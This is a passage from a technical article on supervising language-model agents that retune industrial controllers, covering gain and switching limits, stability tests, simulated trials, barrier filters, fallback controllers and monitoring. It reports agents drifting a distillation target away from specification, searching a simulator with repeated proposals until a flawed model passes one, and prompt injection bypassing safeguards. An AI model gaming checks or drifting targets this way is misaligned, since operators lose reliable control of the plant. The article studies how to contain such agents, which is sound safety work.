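| 0.5 cm | 7 |
| 1 cm | 3 |
| 2 cm | 1 |
| 4 cm or more | No update |

This would have stopped the divergence above at the first reload, because the gain can be at most 1.86 when the error is 1.4 cm. When no update is possible, the old operator stays in use. On the tank, it must keep running with its memory intact, because reloading it caused the divergence.

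In the state-triggered version, the engineer instead fixes the largest gain, and software waits until the state is small enough to install a new operator. If the tank's agent may use gains of up to 3, it can do this once the error is within 1 cm. Allowing higher gains means a longer wait. In both versions, updates are hardest to make when the plant is far from its target, which may be when a new controller would help most.

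The choice of r_i also depends on the disturbances. Saccani and colleagues suggest simulating a baseline controller and making r_i proportional to the size of the simulated state, so that the budget is large at first and shrinks later. In the energy version r_i must approach zero, so on a plant with persistent noise the permitted updates become rarer. If the engineer measures signals by their peak instead, r_i can stay constant, and the theorem guarantees a bounded state. Saccani and colleagues obtain input-to-state stability if every scheduled update satisfies the rule and r_i is the sum of a fading part proportional to the starting error and a part proportional to the largest disturbance.

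### Why the new controller doesn't have to be good

The gain rule doesn't involve the objective function that the new controller tries to minimise, so under this rule the loop remains stable even if an optimiser stops early, uses too few samples or pursues the wrong objective. In model predictive control, by contrast, Galimberti and colleagues point out that engineers typically design the objective function to also serve as a Lyapunov function.

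This makes the method usable with an untrusted agent. A language model could misread "save energy", write a poor cost function or make up the ten numbers, but software needs only the present state and the gain of the result. As long as the target stays fixed, it doesn't need to measure how much one free-text goal differs from another. Software must compute the gain itself, however, because a gain reported by the agent is also untrusted.

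The guarantee doesn't rule out a 9.4 cm swing like the one at q = 10, so each proposal must be checked separately against the limits on the level.

Saccani and colleagues tested the time-scheduled version in two simulations of robots with nonlinear friction. In the "mountains" problem, two robots pass through a narrow valley without colliding. Software attempted an update every 0.1 seconds, planning 25 steps ahead. They compared this with a fixed neural controller of the kind Furieri and colleagues developed, trained offline over the full 100 steps. Over 50 runs, updating reduced the average cost by 35.1%. With two sudden pushes that were not in the offline training, the reduction was 40.3%.

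In the other simulation, one robot followed a circular path past two moving obstacles for 300 steps. The software attempted an update at every step and stopped each optimisation after 100 passes of gradient descent, whether or not it had converged. Over 50 runs, the cost was lower and varied less than with the fixed controller or with a planner that recomputed a sequence of commands at every step. Saccani and colleagues show this in box plots but give no percentage.

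These results show that online updates improve performance. They give little evidence of how much the gain rule matters, because no run used the same updates without the rule. Neither simulation used the state-triggered version. The theorem also assumes an exact model, and Saccani and colleagues leave model error to future work. Furieri and colleagues' limit allows for model error but assumes a fixed M, so neither guarantee fully covers an agent that keeps updating M on a real plant.

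### Averaging two stable controllers

Averaging the agent's command with that of a trusted controller, as a cautious engineer might, can fail even if both controllers are stable.

A triple integrator is a plant in which the command u sets the third derivative of the position y. With the controller u = −(a·y″ + b·y′ + c·y), the closed loop has the characteristic polynomial s³ + as² + bs + c. The loop is stable exactly when a, b and c are positive and ab exceeds c.

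| Controller | Polynomial | ab | c | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | s³ + 10s² + 10s + 99 | 100 | 99 | Yes |
| Trusted | s³ + 0.1s² + 0.1s + 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Average | s³ + 5.05s² + 5.05s + 49.5 | 25.5 | 49.5 | No |

With the gains weighted equally, oscillations double about every 2.2 units of time. The blend is unstable whenever the agent's weight is between about 0.001% and 99%, so reducing that weight to 1% would not help. Averaging the gains also averages c, but the product ab falls far below the average of the two products.

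Both controllers in this example are close to instability, but a better choice of trusted controller would not rule out the problem. Li, Yang and colleagues study linear plants with at least two states and as many independent inputs as states. They prove that, for almost any trusted linear controller and any fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1, some second stabilising controller makes the blend unstable.

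The Youla form offers a safe way to average controllers if the plant is already stable and the model is exact. A weighted sum of stable operators is stable, so software can blend the operators M instead of the controllers. It replays the measured surprises in one simulated plant per controller, as Nakamura and colleagues' algorithm does, and averages the resulting commands. The weights can change at any speed, because a mixture of bounded commands is bounded. The switching between mild and strong integral gains that made the tank's loop diverge earlier would then be harmless. The method works only for controllers that stabilise the model, so it can't include a neural network that nobody has checked.

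### Letting confidence fall

Li, Yang and colleagues handle an unchecked controller by reducing its weight over time. Their plant has a known linear part and an unknown nonlinear remainder. The trusted controller is a linear one designed from the known part, and the black box is a neural network that they can query but not change. The command is

u_t = λ_t·(black-box command) + (1 − λ_t)·(trusted command).

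The confidence λ_t starts at 1 and falls by at least a fixed amount α at every step, or faster if the black box appears from the observed data to be performing badly. Unless the state reaches its target exactly, the black box loses all influence after at most about 1/α steps, and the trusted controller then runs alone. From that point the state decays exponentially if the nonlinear remainder is small enough for the trusted controller to handle.

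Under the theorem, the state can still grow a great deal before then. Suppose the bound allows it to grow by 10% per step while the black box has influence. The state could reach 2.6 times its starting size with α = 0.1, or nearly 14,000 times its starting size with α = 0.01, and the loop would still count as exponentially stable. An engineer therefore has to choose α according to how much growth the plant can survive. On a plant that runs for months, someone must also decide when to restore confidence, and each reset could allow the state to grow again.

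Li, Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The trusted controller used mass and length values that were wrong by about 50%. Two of the four pre-trained neural controllers became unstable when the pole started at a large angle, while the adaptive blend stayed stable. In a simulation of electric-vehicle charging based on real data, the black box was trained on data from before COVID-19, and the blend performed as well as it did on days from that period. After working from home changed charging demand, the blend earned an average total reward of 1951.2, compared with 1540.3 for the black box alone.

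Confidence can also apply to predictions instead of controllers. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) mixes a machine-learning forecast with a nominal one and gives the result to a model predictive controller. The algorithm adjusts the mixing weight using observed forecast errors, but with a delay, because it can check a forecast of the next k steps only after those steps have passed. The guarantee is on the competitive ratio, the total cost divided by the lowest cost possible with hindsight. This ratio is close to 1 when forecasts are good and rises gradually as they become less accurate. For the tank's demand forecast, blending predictions is safer than blending gains, because in a linear loop with fixed feedback gains a forecast error acts like a wrong reference, not a wrong gain.

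### Letting a solver write the controller

An agent can also choose the requirements and leave the controller to a solver. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes S2C, a system that does this before the loop starts operating. One language-model agent turns a written request into numerical requirements, such as a settling time. A solver then looks for a controller that meets them, and software tests it in simulation. If the test fails, another language-model agent revises the requirements.

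The solver minimises a bound on the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which the loop can amplify the energy of a disturbance. For a linear plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu with feedback u = Kx, it also requires

AP + BY + (AP + BY)ᵀ + 2αP < 0, with K = YP⁻¹.

P is a positive definite matrix, and α is now the required decay rate of the state. If the solver finds P and Y, V = xᵀP⁻¹x is a Lyapunov function that shrinks at rate 2α or faster. A poorly chosen specification can have no solution or produce a sluggish controller, but any valid solution stabilises the modelled plant.

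On 14 benchmark plants with two to four states, S2C found a stabilising controller every time with GPT-5 (2025). With DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B, its success rate was in the mid-to-high 80% range. A single call to the solver without the agents succeeded on 57%.

S2C also met every enforced specification within six rounds on all 14 plants, but overshoot wasn't among them. The system measured overshoot without including it in the solver's constraints. On an unstable plant called NN1, the request gave high priority to an overshoot below 10%:

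| Round | Overshoot | Settling time | Decay rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 18.6 s | 0.21 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 17.4 s | 0.17 |
| 3 | 58.3% | 16.8 s | 0.28 |
| 5 | 34.2% | 15.9 s | 0.31 |
| Required | Below 10% | 16 s | 0.244 |

The final controller had a certified H-infinity bound of 18, within the required 20, but its overshoot was more than three times the limit. GPT-5 correctly attributed this to the solver's equations, which didn't constrain overshoot, and recommended either accepting the design or changing the method. For a water tank, a certificate of this kind would cover how quickly the level settles, but not whether the tank overflows before then.

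The decay constraint should have ruled out the table's round 0 design, because 0.21 is below 0.244. No agent had revised the specifications at that point. Li, Li and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so software that receives a certified controller should recompute the closed-loop eigenvalues before using it. The certificate also assumes an exact linear model, measurements of the full state and an actuator without limits. If an agent repeated the synthesis while the plant was running, each new K would count as a switch and need a dwell time.

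## Checking each proposal before it reaches the plant

Limits on retuning, switching and the form of a controller protect a plant only if software enforces them on every proposal. The quickest checks usually come first, so that malformed or forbidden proposals don't take up simulator time.

| Check | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Every value is one that engineers permit | Every permitted combination is safe |
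| Rate limit and timer | Changes are slow or rare enough for the loop to absorb | The constants behind the limits are right |
| Stability test | The modelled loop settles if the settings stay fixed | The model is accurate |
| Simulated trial | The modelled plant stays within its limits during the trial | The model, starting state and expected disturbances are right |
| Filter on the command | The plant does not cross a stated limit | Disturbances are bounded and the actuator is strong enough |
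| Monitoring | A harmful change comes to light within a known time | The measurements reveal the harm |
| Return to a trusted controller | The plant recovers | The hand-over comes early enough and the equipment works |

### Format, range and timing

Software first checks that the agent's proposal is a command it can carry out. In Vyas and Mercangöz's chemical plant, it rejects unknown command types, unknown equipment and set points outside their ranges. The distillation controller in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* also requires the target for the light component to be higher in the column's top product than in its bottom product.

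Values that are each in range can still be risky together, as with the tank's lowest k and strong integral gain. Software therefore has to check the complete set of values that would be in force after the change. If the set fails, rejecting it is safer than clipping one value, because the agent may have chosen the values to work together.

Rate limiters and timers come next, and they affect what the later checks have to test. When a limiter turns a sudden change requested by the agent into a ramp, a simulated trial has to include that ramp, because that is what the plant will receive.

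### A stability test on a model

For a linear loop, software can write down the polynomial whose roots are the loop's eigenvalues. The Routh–Hurwitz test then determines from the coefficients whether all the roots have negative real parts. A delay makes the exact equation harder to handle, so engineers often replace the delay with a ratio of two polynomials, called a Padé approximation. For the tank under proportional control with a delay of τ, the simplest approximation gives

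(τ/2)s² + (1 − kτ/2)s + k = 0,

which passes the test whenever kτ is below 2. The true limit is π/2, or about 1.57. With k = 1 per minute and a delay of 1.8 minutes, the loop would pass and still be unstable.

A second test keeps the exact delay and catches this error. It computes the phase margin, which is how much more lag the loop could have, at the frequency where its gain is one, before becoming unstable. In this example the margin is −13 degrees, so the test rejects the proposed gain.

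In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, researchers at Zhejiang University used both tests to train a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to tune PID controllers. These controllers combine proportional and integral action with a term for the error's rate of change. In the final training stage, gains that failed either test received the lowest possible reward, however good the response looked otherwise.

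When the trained model proposes gains for a loop, software simulates the loop's response to a new set point. The software accepts the gains if the output settles within 5% of the set point, overshoots by less than 15% and ends with an error below 1%. Otherwise, the model receives the result and proposes new gains, with a limit of eight attempts in total. The researchers compared this model with two larger ones on 200 simulated processes, each with one or two lags and a delay.

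| Model | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on worked examples | 86.5% | 95% |
| The same model after training with the stability tests | 94% | 95% |

Further attempts did not help the untrained small model, because in all 169 failures it repeated the controller gains that software had just rejected. Training with the stability tests mainly improved the first attempt.

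The same simulator served as both the check on the gains and the plant, so these rates measure how often a model's gains pass the check. The paper acknowledges that it does not show the gains are ready for a plant, because it did not test actuator limits, measurement noise or errors in the process model.

### A simulated trial

A stability test does not account for actuator limits or the plant's present state. A simulated trial accounts for both, but only over the period it simulates. Software copies the present state into a plant model, applies the proposal and runs the model faster than real time.

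Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, use such a trial to approve new controller gains. A roll-to-roll machine pulls a continuous sheet of film or foil through driven rollers and has to keep its tension steady. A language model proposes new gains, and software approves them only if the simulation meets three criteria:

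- The motor torques and their rates of change stay within limits.
- A score that combines tracking error, overshoot and settling time is better than the current controller's.
- The output never strays from its reference by more than a set tolerance, even if the model's parameters are wrong by up to a chosen amount.

The second and third criteria are weaker than they look because the score is the square root of the sum of squares of three numbers in different units. In one simulation, the tracking error was 0.38 newtons, the settling time 1.62 seconds and the overshoot 16.3%. If the score uses overshoot in per cent, a proposal that lowered it by one percentage point could raise the tracking error to 5.6 newtons and still count as an improvement. Dividing each number by its permitted maximum would prevent this.

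The third criterion works poorly when the reference changes suddenly. In the tension test, the reference for one section of the sheet steps from 20 to 44 newtons, so the error at that moment is 24 newtons under any controller. Unless the check ignores the first moments after the step, the tolerance must be above 24 newtons, which would accept many poor controllers.

Two approved changes reduced the tracking error in the tension test from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons. In a test with a change of speed, three changes reduced it from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons. A model predictive controller had errors of 1.62 and 1.01 newtons in the same two tests. The "real" machine in both tests was a second simulation, although the abstract describes a laboratory-scale system. Li and colleagues leave hardware tests to future work. The model used to approve changes was deliberately inaccurate, with friction a third too low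 and sections of sheet a sixth too short. The results therefore show that retuning can work with a poor model, but they give little evidence that the checks prevented harm, because every run included them.

Vyas and Mercangöz did make that comparison, in 20 simulated fault scenarios. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They tried five ways to check the agent's proposals, all after the same format and range check:

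| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, one decision per event | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further check | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulated trial | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulated trial | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

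No method was best in every case, and with only one run per cell, differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. The judge is the least convincing safeguard because it is the same model as the agent, so it may make the same mistakes, and because it does not calculate what the plant will do.

Adding a trial to the fixed rules never reduced the stops by more than one, and with Llama it increased them from seven to nine. This may be partly because the combined check rejected any proposal whose simulation crossed a protective limit, even if doing nothing would cross it sooner. When the trial was the only check, software could instead apply the best available mitigation if it was better than doing nothing.

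With the fixed rules in place, the agent also had to cite evidence and procedures, which may have helped Llama more than the rules themselves. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama issued no command without the rules but started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes with them.

All the trials used an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its hidden state and current faults. No such copy exists for a real plant, so the trials tested approval by simulation under favourable conditions.

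### Safe steps that add up to a dangerous drift

Testing proposals one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many of them. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a language model sets purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes. Software simulates 30 minutes of operation under each proposal and checks nine limits. After a 20% rise in feed at one operating point, the unchecked agent abandoned the specification in six of ten runs. It adopted the column's drifting composition as its new target, then kept moving the target as the column drifted further from the specification.

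Each early target was close to the column's current state, so its trial passed all nine limits. The check began blocking proposals only after the column had drifted close to a limit. It still cut the largest accumulated error in ten runs from 11.5 to 0.77. A one-line change to the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs. Software could also have caught the drift by limiting each target's total distance from the specification.

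Badly placed limits caused far more interventions than the drift did. The top product's purity specification, 99%, was also the upper safety limit, and ordinary control often left the purity a few hundredths of a percentage point above it. Of 590 blocked proposals, 534 involved a specification equal to a limit, and in 221 cases software replaced the specification with the same value. At another operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first decision because there was no earlier target to fall back on. The gap between a target and a limit therefore has to be larger than the plant's normal variation.

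### A barrier filter on every command

The checks described so far act on settings, which change a few times an hour. A control barrier function acts on the command at every control step, so it also covers the commands that the inner loop computes from approved settings.

Take the plant dx/dt = u with the limit x ≤ 1, and let h = 1 − x be the remaining distance. The filter allows this distance to shrink no faster than exponentially:

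dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Since dh/dt = −u, the condition becomes

u ≤ α(1 − x).

At x = 0.9 and α = 2, the largest permitted command is 0.2. If the inner loop proposes u = 1, the filter cuts it to 0.2. Smaller commands pass unchanged. If the proposals stay at 1, the distance to the limit at x = 1 is 0.1e^(−2t), so x approaches the limit without reaching it. If x starts above 1, any permitted command is negative and moves x back toward 1.

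The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. Suppose an unmodelled inflow w adds to the command, so that dx/dt = u + w. If the inner loop keeps commanding more than the filter allows, x settles at 1 + w/α. With w = 0.1 and α = 2, x settles at 1.05, above the limit of 1. If engineers know that w never exceeds w̄, the filter can allow for it by requiring u ≤ α(1 − x) − w̄.

A larger α reduces the error that w causes, but the filter has to run more often. If it recalculates the command at intervals of T and holds it in between, the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − αT each time, so it stays positive only if αT is below 1. With α = 2 and T = 0.8, x goes from 0.9 to 1.06, then back to 0.96. With T = 1, it swings between 0.9 and 1.1 while the proposals stay high. This rapid reversal at a boundary, known as chattering, can wear out a valve. A cruder filter that reverses the command whenever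 x exceeds the limit would chatter at any sampling rate.

Two limits can also conflict. If a pump needs u to be at least 0.3, no command satisfies both rules at x = 0.9. The software then needs a fixed order of priority for the limits.

### One agent per loop, with fixed selectors

Process plants have long settled such conflicts with selectors, which pass on the smaller or larger of two requests. Suppose the tank's level controller asks for a valve opening of 60%, overflow protection asks for at most 35%, and a pump needs at least 40%. The order of the selectors decides the outcome:

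- min(max(60, 40), 35) = 35, so overflow protection has priority.
- max(min(60, 35), 40) = 40, so the pump has priority.

Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, keep this logic and give each feedback loop its own language-model agent. Each agent receives only its loop's measured variable, set point, priority and selector type. An orchestrator combines the agents' requests. Nogueira and Skogestad tested one orchestrator built from fixed rules and another based on Claude, which ran at a slower pace.

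The test case was ventilating a dairy barn over four days with weather from different seasons. The agents used Qwen 2.5 7B on a single consumer graphics card and made a decision every five minutes. Nogueira and Skogestad emphasise that the results can be audited, because each action comes with a written reason for the operators' logbook. These records help people investigate a decision, but they are not evidence that the barn stayed at the right temperature.

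Fixed selectors always choose between the agents' requests by the same rules, but the request they choose can still be wrong. If the overflow agent misread the level and asked for 90%, the selectors would pass on the level controller's 60%. A protective limit therefore still needs a conventional controller or interlock behind it. The guarantee that the rules will be followed also holds only if a language model can't overrule the selectors.

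### Within the limits but not under control

A filter can keep the plant's state within its limits at every moment without making it settle at its target. Suppose the plant dx/dt = u has limits at −1 and 1, and α = 2. If an agent alternates between proposing 4 and −4, for one unit of time each, x swings between −0.76 and 0.76 forever. If the agent always proposes 1, x moves to the upper limit, even if the target is zero.

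Stability needs a separate condition, for example that V = x² shrinks at rate γ or faster:

2xu ≤ −γx².

At x = 0.9 and γ = 1, this condition requires u ≤ −0.45. The barrier filter would allow u = 0.2, which moves x away from zero. Under the stricter condition, the agent can never move the plant away from its target, even temporarily.

The filter also changes the loop that engineers analysed. On the tank, the integrator keeps accumulating error while the filter limits the valve. Once the filter stops limiting the valve, the stored error can push the level well past its set point. Stopping the integrator while the filter is active prevents this build-up, but the combined loop still needs its own stability analysis.

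### Monitoring a change after it takes effect

Monitoring compares the plant's response with what the approved change should produce. Suppose the tank runs under proportional control with k = 0.5, and demand never varies by more than 0.1 cubic metres per minute. The input-to-state bound is then

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−0.5t)·|x(0)| + 10 cm.

If the level starts 30 cm off target, it must be within about 14 cm of it after four minutes. If it is still 20 cm off, the gain, the sensor or the assumption about demand is wrong, and software can undo the change.

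Li and colleagues instead flag the machine when its performance differs from a baseline by more than two standard deviations, and a language model then tries to retune the controller. For a single normally distributed measure, this threshold would give a false alarm in about one check out of 22. Each false alarm would prompt the agent to retune a healthy loop in response to noise, so software should wait for several alarms in a row before starting a retune.

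Monitoring also has to outlast the fault that prompted the change. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations, a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, and the unchecked agent repeatedly cut throughput and moved the pressure set point. These changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column and drained the reflux drum, which stopped the plant after about 237 minutes, when the fault was already gone. With the judge, the plant stopped after about 246 minutes. Monitoring only the reactor pressure would have missed the falling level in the drum.

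### Handing over while recovery is still possible

A trusted controller can protect the plant only if it takes over early enough. Suppose the factory stops drawing water while the tank's valve is fully open, letting in 1 cubic metre per minute and raising the level by 50 cm per minute. If software checks the level every 12 seconds, the water can rise 10 cm before the valve is ordered to close. The valve then takes a minute to close at a steady speed, during which the water rises another 25 cm. The trusted controller must therefore take over while the level is at least 35 cm below the rim. If the valve is only half open, a margin of about 11 cm is enough.

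Lui Sha and co-workers developed the Simplex architecture around this idea in the 1990s. A complex, untrusted controller normally runs the plant, while a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor hands control to the simple one before the plant leaves the region from which it can recover.

A Lyapunov function can define that region. Suppose the tank's trusted controller uses k = 0.5 and the mild integral gain, and the tank overflows 20 cm above the set point. With steady demand, the energy x² + z², where x is the level relative to the set point and z is the accumulated error, never rises under this controller. The tank therefore cannot overflow from any state whose energy is below 400. If the level is 15 cm above the set point and z is −25 centimetre-minutes, the energy is 850, and the level would peak at about 21 cm even if the trusted controller took over immediately. A monitor based only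 on the level would show a 5 cm margin in that state. The energy limit has to be set below 400 to allow for changes in demand and for growth in the energy between checks.

Predictive safety filters are a design associated with Wabersich and Zeilinger. At every step, the filter simulates the agent's command for one step and then looks for a series of backup commands that keeps the plant within its limits and ends in a region where the trusted controller is safe. If it finds one, it applies the agent's command and stores the backup plan. If not, it looks for the command closest to the agent's that has a backup plan, and if that search fails too, it follows the plan from the previous step. A safe plan always exists as long as the first step had one, the model is accurate and disturbances stay within their assumed bounds.

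An ordinary 30-minute trial lacks this requirement on the final state, so a proposal can pass even though the plant is heading for a limit when the trial ends.

The fallback must not depend on the agent's recent choices. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, the check eventually blocked the drifting agent, but it restored the last accepted target, which had also drifted. It then rejected the agent's attempt to return to the specification because the sudden change would have required a negative flow. Keeping the last setting is reasonable after a missed call, but after misbehaviour the plant needs a fallback that engineers chose in advance and a gradual route back to it.

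Handing control back and forth can also destabilise the loop, since each change counts as a switch. Hysteresis prevents this by returning control to the agent only once the state is well inside the safe region and a dwell time has passed. The dwell time should delay only the return to the agent, because emergency hand-overs must be immediate.

Sometimes a plant cannot keep producing safely. In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, the condenser lost cooling, and none of the single actions they evaluated kept the plant within its limits. The right fallback was to call for help or shut down in an orderly way. Even a correct emergency command can fail if the equipment is faulty. In the same plant, an interlock can command the hydrogen vent to open fully while a fault keeps it partly blocked.

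### Agents that resubmit until something passes

Most of these systems return rejected proposals to the agent with an explanation, so that it can correct them. This also gives bad proposals more chances to pass. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of four bad proposals is 19%. Vyas and Mercangöz allowed four proposals per decision, and in one version the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault persisted. That allows up to 48 proposals an hour, and if all 48 were bad, the chance of accepting at least one would be 91%.

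A simulator's errors aren't independent, because it gives the same result each time it tests the same proposal from the same state. But an agent that varies its proposals in response to feedback is searching the model, and it may find a setting that works in simulation only because the model is wrong. More precise feedback speeds up this search. Software can guard against this by testing the final candidate on a second model with different parameters and giving the agent no details of the result.

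The agent still needs some chances to revise. In the configuration with repeated decisions and a simulated trial, GPT-5 nano's first proposal passed the default criterion only 3% of the time, so the good results depended on revisions and mitigations. The cap on attempts should apply to each decision and to the total over several hours. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), the agent proposes, simulates and revises until it reaches a fixed limit. Control then passes to a conservative fallback policy or a human operator.

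### What cybersecurity agencies ask for

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint principles for using AI in critical infrastructure. They ask operators to understand AI's risks, decide whether a use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. They also ask operators to include AI systems in their incident response plans.

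The agencies warn that an attacker can get around safety measures with prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an AI model reads. Run-time checks outside the model can still block a harmful command if the attacker cannot alter their code, limits or sensor data. The agencies also warn that changes to a production process can make an AI model less accurate over time. Such changes can also make the plant model used in a stability test or simulated trial less accurate, so operators should revalidate it after changing equipment.

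The agencies say that language models typically work in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant, and that predictive models work closer to the equipment. A language model that retunes the tank's controller would be much closer to the process than the language models the agencies describe.

They also warn that false alarms distract operators and that reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to run equipment by hand. Both problems weaken any design whose last fallback is a person. The tank's last fallback is manual control of the valve, so operators would need regular practice with the agent switched off.

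## Testing the loop and comparing the agent with simpler tuners

To find out whether the agent improves the loop, engineers have to run the same loop without the agent, and again with a simpler tuner in its place. Checking each proposed setting can keep a bad one from reaching the plant, but it does not show that the loop works better with the agent.

### A test plan for the tank

Four versions of the tank's loop are worth comparing:

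- The agent runs as designed, with all its limits and checks.
- The gains stay at their starting values.
- The gains stay at the values the agent reached by the end of an earlier run.
- A conventional tuner replaces the agent, with the same logs, permitted ranges and number of trials.

The third version shows whether the agent has to keep running. If the loop performs as well with the agent's gains frozen, engineers can keep those gains and switch the agent off. The loop then needs no limits on retuning or switching.

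All four versions should face the same demand, sensor noise and starting levels, so that engineers can compare them run by run. The cost should count valve movement as well as error:

J = (total absolute error) + w·(total valve movement).

With the weight w at zero, the test favours high gains. A higher gain k shrinks the tank's lasting error, but raising k from 0.5 to 5 also makes each millimetre of sensor noise move the valve ten times as far. Engineers should fix w before the test, because its value can determine which tuner wins.

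The next step is to repeat the comparison with faults:

| Fault | Setting for the tank | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | Decisions take 1, 3 or 10 minutes | Swings in the level, or expired answers that still take effect |
| Failed calls | 5% of calls fail, first at random, then in outages of six calls on average | Half-applied changes, or temporary set points that never expire |
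| Slower level sensor | Readings are 2 seconds old instead of 1 | How soon monitoring detects the growing oscillation at k = 0.2 with the strong integral gain |
| Changed valve | The valve delivers 10% more water | Whether the agent still beats fixed gains |
| Sensor drift | The reading falls by 1 cm a day | Retuning that responds to the drift |
| Quiet period | Demand stays constant for a day | Gains that wander although nothing is wrong |

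Measurement drift is worth testing separately. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* summarises an experiment in which a language model failed to regulate a water tank by controlling it directly. When the model instead supervised a PID controller, it improved the normal response, but its gain changes became irregular when the measurements kept drifting.

### What ten successful runs prove

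If a loop fails in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%. For ten runs,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

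A loop that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of passing ten runs in a row. Comparing two tuners takes even more runs. If one fails 20% of the time and the other 5%, engineers need about 75 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An estimated failure rate depends on what varies between runs. Ten runs with the same prompt on the same simulated plant differ only in the model's random sampling, so they measure how repeatable its answers are in that setup. They don't give a failure rate for another plant or a reworded prompt.

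### One reactor and four coupled tanks

*Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models with conventional tuners on simulated plants. Its main model was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a factory's own workstation.

The easiest plant was a chemical reactor with one control loop. The conventional method, relay tuning, briefly replaces the controller with a switch that pushes the input up and down until the output oscillates. A formula then turns the size and period of the oscillation into gains. Relay tuning reached an accumulated error of 0.106, close to the 0.102 from a numerical search. The language model reached 0.162 with 18 rounds of feedback from the simulator.

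The hardest plant had four tanks and two pumps. Each pump feeds one lower tank directly and the other through an upper tank, and the path through the upper tank has the stronger effect. In the test, the level in one lower tank had to rise while the level in the other fell. Each of the two controllers had a proportional and an integral gain, so a tuner had to choose four numbers. The quantity to minimize was the tracking error plus 0.75 times the pump movement.

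| Method | Tracking error | Pump movement | Cost | Runs with a cost below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 22.7 | 0 | 22.7 | |
| Relay tuning, one loop at a time | 21.7 | 9.3 | 28.6 | |
| Language model without process knowledge | 23.9 | 7.8 | 29.7 | |
| Local optimiser from balanced gains | | | 28.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Language model told about the coupling | 11.6 | 7.0 | 16.9 | 10 of 10 |
| The same, followed by the local optimiser | 9.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 10 of 10 |
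| Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, followed by the local optimiser | 10.1 | 1.3 | 11.1 | 10 of 10 |

Relay tuning tracked slightly better than no control, but moved the pumps so much that its cost was higher. The local optimiser failed because it started from gains that treated both loops equally and could not cross the region of high cost around them. The language model's proposals gave the optimiser a better starting point, which is the strongest evidence for the model in this benchmark.

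Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, published in 2002, did better still. An engineer moves the pumps through a series of steps once and records the levels y. The engineer also chooses how quickly the finished loop should respond, through a number a between 0 and 1. Software then calculates the reference that would have produced the recorded levels if the loop already responded that way:

r[k] = (y[k] − a·y[k−1]) / (1 − a).

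If a is 0.9 and a level rose from 1.0 to 1.1 in one step, the reference would have been 2.0 and the error 0.9. The right controller would have turned these calculated errors into the recorded pump voltages, so a least-squares fit finds the proportional and integral gains that come closest to doing so. The method needs one experiment, plus closed-loop trials to choose a and refine the result. It took about 270 trials in total, compared with 420 for the language model and optimiser together.

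The ranking of the last two rows depends on the weight given to pump movement. The language model's controller tracks better, so it would rank above the other if that weight fell below about 0.4. However, Shu and colleagues report that the region near the other solution contained a better controller at every weight they tried.

In another test, the language model chose the response time for Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning. It gave a usable value in eight of ten cases and reached its output limit in the other two. Using the median of the rise times in the same data worked in all ten, with almost the same final cost (11.17 against 11.19). The difference of two cases in ten could easily be due to chance, but the median doesn't require a language model and always gives a value.

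The model did better against general-purpose search. Its cost was 16.9 after 18 trials, while differential evolution, a global search method, was still at 25.6 after 40 trials and needed about 360 to become reliable. On a plant with three inputs and three outputs, the model and local optimiser together needed about 294 trials, while differential evolution needed 2,400. Shu and colleagues did not try Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning on that plant, so a conventional method might again have done better.

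### An answer in the prompt

The language model's ten runs on the four tanks gave similar results. In each run, one proportional gain was 20 to 29 times the other, and the costs differed by only about 0.2 between runs. Shu and colleagues first attributed this to the model's reasoning about the coupling. To check, they removed a sentence from the prompt saying that one loop should dominate, and the results did not change.

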